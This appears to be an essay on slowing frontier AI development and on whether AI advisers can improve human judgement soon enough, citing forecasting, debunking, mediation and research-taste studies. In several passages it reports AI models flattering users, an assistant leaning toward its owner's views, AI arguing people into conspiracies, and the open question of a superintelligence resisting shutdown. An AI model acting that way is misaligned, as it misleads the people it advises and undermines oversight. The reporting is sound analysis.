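In 2026, slowing down gained support inside the AI companies. In July, more than 1,200 of their employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

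In September Amodei called for an immediate slowdown, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed. But the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). The agreement produced no obvious slowdown. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before.

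Amodei wants to slow AI down but considers stopping it "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build strong AI first. Lifland (2026) answers in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so a slowdown by the United States alone could not last long enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. The disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. Amodei's approach might be enough if alignment takes a year or two, but only a deal with China could provide ten years.

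Enforcing a delay could be dangerous too. At a November conference, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in training frontier models. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected that a ban would require "an exhaustive surveillance state", as Constantin (2026) reports in *DealBook AGI panel*. This seems exaggerated for now, since the largest training runs need huge data centres and scarce chips, which inspectors can monitor without monitoring everyone. The objection will be stronger if ordinary computers become able to do the same work.

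For a delay to be feasible and useful, the United States and China would at least have to agree to it and be able to check each other's compliance. Bostrom suggests they could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors verify that their biggest AI centres are idle. Both countries would also have to fund the safety work and pass the laws that the delay was meant to allow, and agree beforehand on what would end the delay.

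A one-year delay would probably be easier to agree on than a ten-year one. A year could give companies time for the tests and security work they now rush, but it would do almost nothing to improve public morals. A thirty-year halt might do more, but it would have to last through eight American presidential elections while the means of breaking it became steadily cheaper.

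## Whether AI could improve human judgement in time

People could narrow the gap by delaying strong AI or by getting ready for it faster. Many who worry about AI hope that AI itself will help speed up the preparation. A system that warned a minister of a disaster, or found a deal that two rival states had missed, might save years. In the argument's notation, the time saved is *h*.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that people start now to build and test AI tools for weighing evidence, making deals and advising on decisions, so that these are already in wide use when AI begins to transform research. They also want governments to remove the bureaucratic obstacles that make advanced AI needlessly hard for officials to use. For example, if a ministry took two years to approve new software, its officials would be getting advice from an outdated system.

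Tools for weighing evidence would mainly improve foresight, and tools for making deals would help people act together. For example, an AI mediator could ask the United States and China, in confidence, for the least that each would accept, then search thousands of possible terms for a set that satisfied both. It is less clear which tool would make either country care more about everyone else.

### Forecasts and facts

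Forecasting is the easiest of these skills to test, because forecasts can be checked against what happened. Researchers usually grade forecasters with the Brier score, the average of (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the probability a forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, scored 0.081 on its benchmark, while the best AI model scored 0.101. If the trend continued, AI would match them around November 2026, though the institute's range ran from December 2025 to January 2028.

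An official could therefore soon have a forecaster as good as the best humans, available cheaply and at any hour. But the benchmark's questions mostly resolve within months and concern events similar to past ones. Models have no track record on unprecedented questions, such as whether the first superintelligence will resist being shut down.

AI can also correct mistaken beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked believers in a conspiracy theory to describe it and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with it. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2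 percent of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

The journal *Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper, as Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports. According to Phelan's summary for the journal's publisher, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026. Their main analyses now cover 2,044 believers and still show a fall in belief of about 20 percent.

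Follow-up experiments suggest that the AI persuaded people mainly through facts. *Just the Facts* (2026) found that the effect persisted when the researchers told people what the AI was trying to do, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. Larger changes of mind were associated with factual argument, not with rapport or storytelling. The method also works on new rumours. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* found that, in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump, a five-turn conversation reduced conspiracy beliefs among 789 Americans more than a fact sheet did. But people who had talked with the AI about the 2025 murder of the activist Charlie Kirk were as inclined as others to see a conspiracy in a mass shooting soon afterwards.

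These results are more hopeful than the surveys in which adults hardly ever changed their moral attitudes permanently. But they concern factual beliefs, and two months is a much shorter test than two years. The same technique can also promote false beliefs. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes four studies in which people named a theory they were unsure about and then talked with an AI instructed to argue for or against it. The AI could persuade them in either direction, so whether such a tool improves judgement depends on who writes its instructions. The researchers had the AI correct its false claims afterwards, which a propagandist would not do.

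### Finding common ground

People who agree on the facts may still disagree about what to do. Google DeepMind built a system to help such people find common ground, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it on 5,734 British adults, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16 (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024).

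The participants worked in small groups, usually of five, but never spoke to each other. Each first wrote a short private opinion. One language model drafted many group statements from these opinions, and another predicted how each member would rank the drafts. The system then held a simulated election among the drafts, using a voting rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Members ranked the leading drafts themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner, and the system used these criticisms to revise it. A full round took about 15 minutes.

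In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, and preferred the machine's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words to the mediators' 105, but people still agreed with them more after Tessler and colleagues controlled for length. The mediators were ordinary participants with some training and the promise of a bonus, so professionals might have done better. Letting people criticise the first statement also helped, since they preferred the revised one in about two thirds of cases.

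Group members also agreed more after deliberating with the machine, but not after simply reading each other's opinions. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side, so an 80–20 split scored 60 points and an even split scored zero. Support for the majority view grew, although the revised statements gave real weight to the minority's criticisms.

The Habermas Machine looks for statements that people will endorse and does not check them against evidence, so a group whose members all underestimated a danger could agree to ignore it. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, accepts the results but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic debate, which private exchanges with a machine leave out. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that researchers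 have speculated about such tools far more than they have tested them.

Negotiations over strong AI would be a harder test. The British volunteers had no reason to lie about the voting age, but a government that knew how the mediator worked would exaggerate its demands. Each side would also have to trust whoever built the mediator, and a Chinese delegation is unlikely to trust Google.

### Use by governments and developers

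There is very little public evidence that a government has made a better decision because of AI advice. In 2025 the British government tried a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures. The tool found nearly the same themes as officials did. Using it saves time and might let ministers read more of what the public tells them, but the trial didn't show that the resulting policy was any better. Evidence of better decisions is hard to get because a government makes each big decision only once. A government could test AI advice on smaller decisions by giving it to randomly chosen local offices and comparing their results with the rest.

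AI companies have better results, though on narrower problems. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to train ten known faults, including deception and flattery, out of models. The best methods significantly reduced all ten. This could help a great deal, but mostly by making strong AI easier to handle rather than by improving human judgement. The agents could also measure their success on public benchmarks, and someone had already decided which faults were worth fixing.

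### Where answers cannot be checked

AI learns fastest when a computer can mark its work. A computer can check whether a proof is valid, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and learn from each result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems. But no program can mark an answer about what people owe to digital minds, or about which safety project should be funded next year.

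Baig, Joren and Benton measured judgement of the second sort in *TASTE* (August 2026). They had an AI model write proposals for safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them, discuss their disagreements in pairs and score them again. They then selected 92 pairs of proposals from the confident verdicts, each with a clear winner. They estimated that another researcher would pick the same winner 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60 percent of the time, or in about 55 pairs. Coin tosses would do at least that well about 4 percent of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

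The test may be unfair to the models. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong doubted that the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, and unlike the researchers, they could not talk things over. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way. Fable 5 also reached 69 percent when the two proposals answered different questions, perhaps because it gave too much weight to how well each proposal fitted the question when both answered the same one.

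A deeper problem is that TASTE measures agreement with experts, and nobody knows whether the experts are right. Estimated agreement among them was only 53 percent before they discussed the proposals. A model could therefore score badly either because it has better judgement than the experts or because it has none. People who want advice on such questions will also struggle to tell a wise adviser from a merely fluent one.

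Models do well at judging research ideas when experiments can settle which was better. In *TasteVal* (2026), the best model beat the expert baseline at this task. But in *IdeaTaste* (2026), which drew on more than 90,000 AI research proposals, experts in blind reviews rated the AI proposals below real papers from 2026. The gap was smallest in presentation and largest in how likely the work was to succeed.

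AI models are getting better at reasoning about questions that evidence cannot settle. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an index that combines three tests of this skill. The main test compares models' ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, with an expert's ratings. Another checks consistency, for instance that a model never rates two events together as more likely than one of them alone. Scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024. Claude Opus 5 had the top score in August, 73.6, and Cooper and colleagues put the practical maximum at about 91. The index still depends largely on one researcher's opinion of what makes a good argument.

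Ethical advice is even harder to grade, and people's approval of it is a poor guide to its quality. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas slightly above that of the philosopher who writes The New York Times's ethics column. But in 2023, Sebastian Krügel and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave contradictory answers about whether to sacrifice one person to save five, and that people's judgements shifted toward whichever answer they read. Most of them thought they would have made the same judgement without it.

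### Who asks, and who listens

Good advice from an AI won't help people who ignore it. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's last flight in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the cold could make the seals fail. Managers under pressure to keep to the schedule overruled them, and seven astronauts died. An AI adviser could have repeated the warning, but a lack of information was not the main problem.

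Much of the race to build strong AI also comes from distrust between rivals, not ignorance of the danger. Anthropic already knew about the danger when it dropped its promise to pause. A company that fears its rivals needs some assurance about what they will do, and in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, more knowledge of everyone's capabilities made disaster more likely. AI could help by making promises easier to verify, for example by inspecting a rival's computer logs without revealing its secrets. Giving each company head better private advice on how to win would help much less.

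People may also choose AI advisers that agree with them. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it flattered users too much. Later that year, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. After talking with a flattering model about a quarrel, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to make up. They also rated the flattering answers as better and trusted that model more, so a company competing for customers has a reason to keep some flattery. Flattering models might serve presidents and company heads especially badly, since many people already flatter them.

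An AI adviser's opinions can also come from its owner. In July 2025, users noticed that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as immigration. xAI changed Grok's instructions. Subtler leanings would be much harder to notice. If most governments took advice from the same two or three models, they would all make the same mistakes.

People can lose skills when a machine does the work for them. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* followed experienced Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found at least one growth in 22.4 percent of patients, down from 28.4 percent before AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics might explain part of the fall. If judgement fades in the same way, officials could become worse at noticing bad advice from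 AI as they come to rely on it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra waits for the user's decision when the consequences are serious, which is sensible but helps only if the user can still decide well.

### The circle

All these obstacles point to a circular problem. People need some wisdom to pick an honest adviser, ask it the right question and accept an unwelcome answer, but they were hoping to get that wisdom from the adviser. The same difficulty arose about drugs, with Russell's physiologists and Sparrow's objection to moral enhancement. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that nobody could supply a complete recipe for surviving technology. He could specify only the qualities people would need, "patience, flexibility, intelligence". AI may supply plenty of intelligence without supplying patience or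 flexibility.

People with poor judgement can still benefit from AI advice, because choosing a good adviser takes less wisdom than being one. Patients choose surgeons by their licences, reputations and survival rates, and governments could choose AI forecasters by their Brier scores. This method works worst where there is no track record, as with ethics or events that have never happened. It also doesn't stop a ruler from seeking advice on how to seize power. Nielsen warns that technologies for augmenting intelligence might protect people against a rogue AI but still create new opportunities for misuse, since they give power to whoever uses them. People who are already fairly responsible would probably gain the most from AI advice, but the danger may come from others.

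### Whether help would arrive soon enough

Even excellent tools save no time until people use them. Suppose they come into wide use after *b* years, and that people then make progress *k* times as fast. After *b* years at the old pace, *M* − *b* years' worth of work remains, and people have *A* − *b* years in which to do it. To be ready when strong AI arrives without any delay, they need

*k* ≥ (*M* − *b*) ÷ (*A* − *b*).

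The table shows how much faster people would have to work than they did when making similar changes in the past. This is based on the optimistic assumption that the tools will be in wide use within a year.

| Change needed, and its usual time | Strong AI in 2 years | Strong AI in 5 years | Strong AI in 14 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law like the EU's AI Act, 5 years | 4 times | No faster | No faster |
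| A treaty like the Montreal Protocol, 15 years | 14 times | 3.5 times | 1.1 times |
| A 20-point shift in public morals, 29 years | 28 times | 7 times | 2.2 times |

If strong AI arrives around 2040, as Erdil predicts, modest help from AI could be enough to get laws and treaties in place in time. If it is two years away, even lawmaking would have to become four times as fast, which is harder than it sounds. The EU's AI Act took 39 months to come into force and another 24 to become enforceable against frontier developers. If AI had made the first stage ten times as fast, the whole process would still have taken about 28 months, a little under half as long as it did. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect slow institutions to hold back even people who have superintelligent advisers.

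Cooper and colleagues argue that whether people deal with AI's risks in time depends heavily on how soon AI can help, compared with how soon it becomes dangerous. They roughly estimate that models will approach the limit of their test of arguments around August 2027. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in the same year, so AI might not give good advice on aligning such a system before the system exists. Developers could improve the odds by training models in this sort of reasoning first, but customers pay mostly for other things, such as code.

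AI companies should adopt these tools fastest, because their staff already use new models within days and don't need a legislature's permission. These staff will also make the earliest decisions about alignment, so a tool that helped a few hundred of them spot a flawed safety test could matter in 2027, while better advice for voters or diplomats would probably come too late by then. But they are also under the most pressure to hurry, so they may be the least free to follow AI advice to stop, even if they are the most willing to use AI advice in general.
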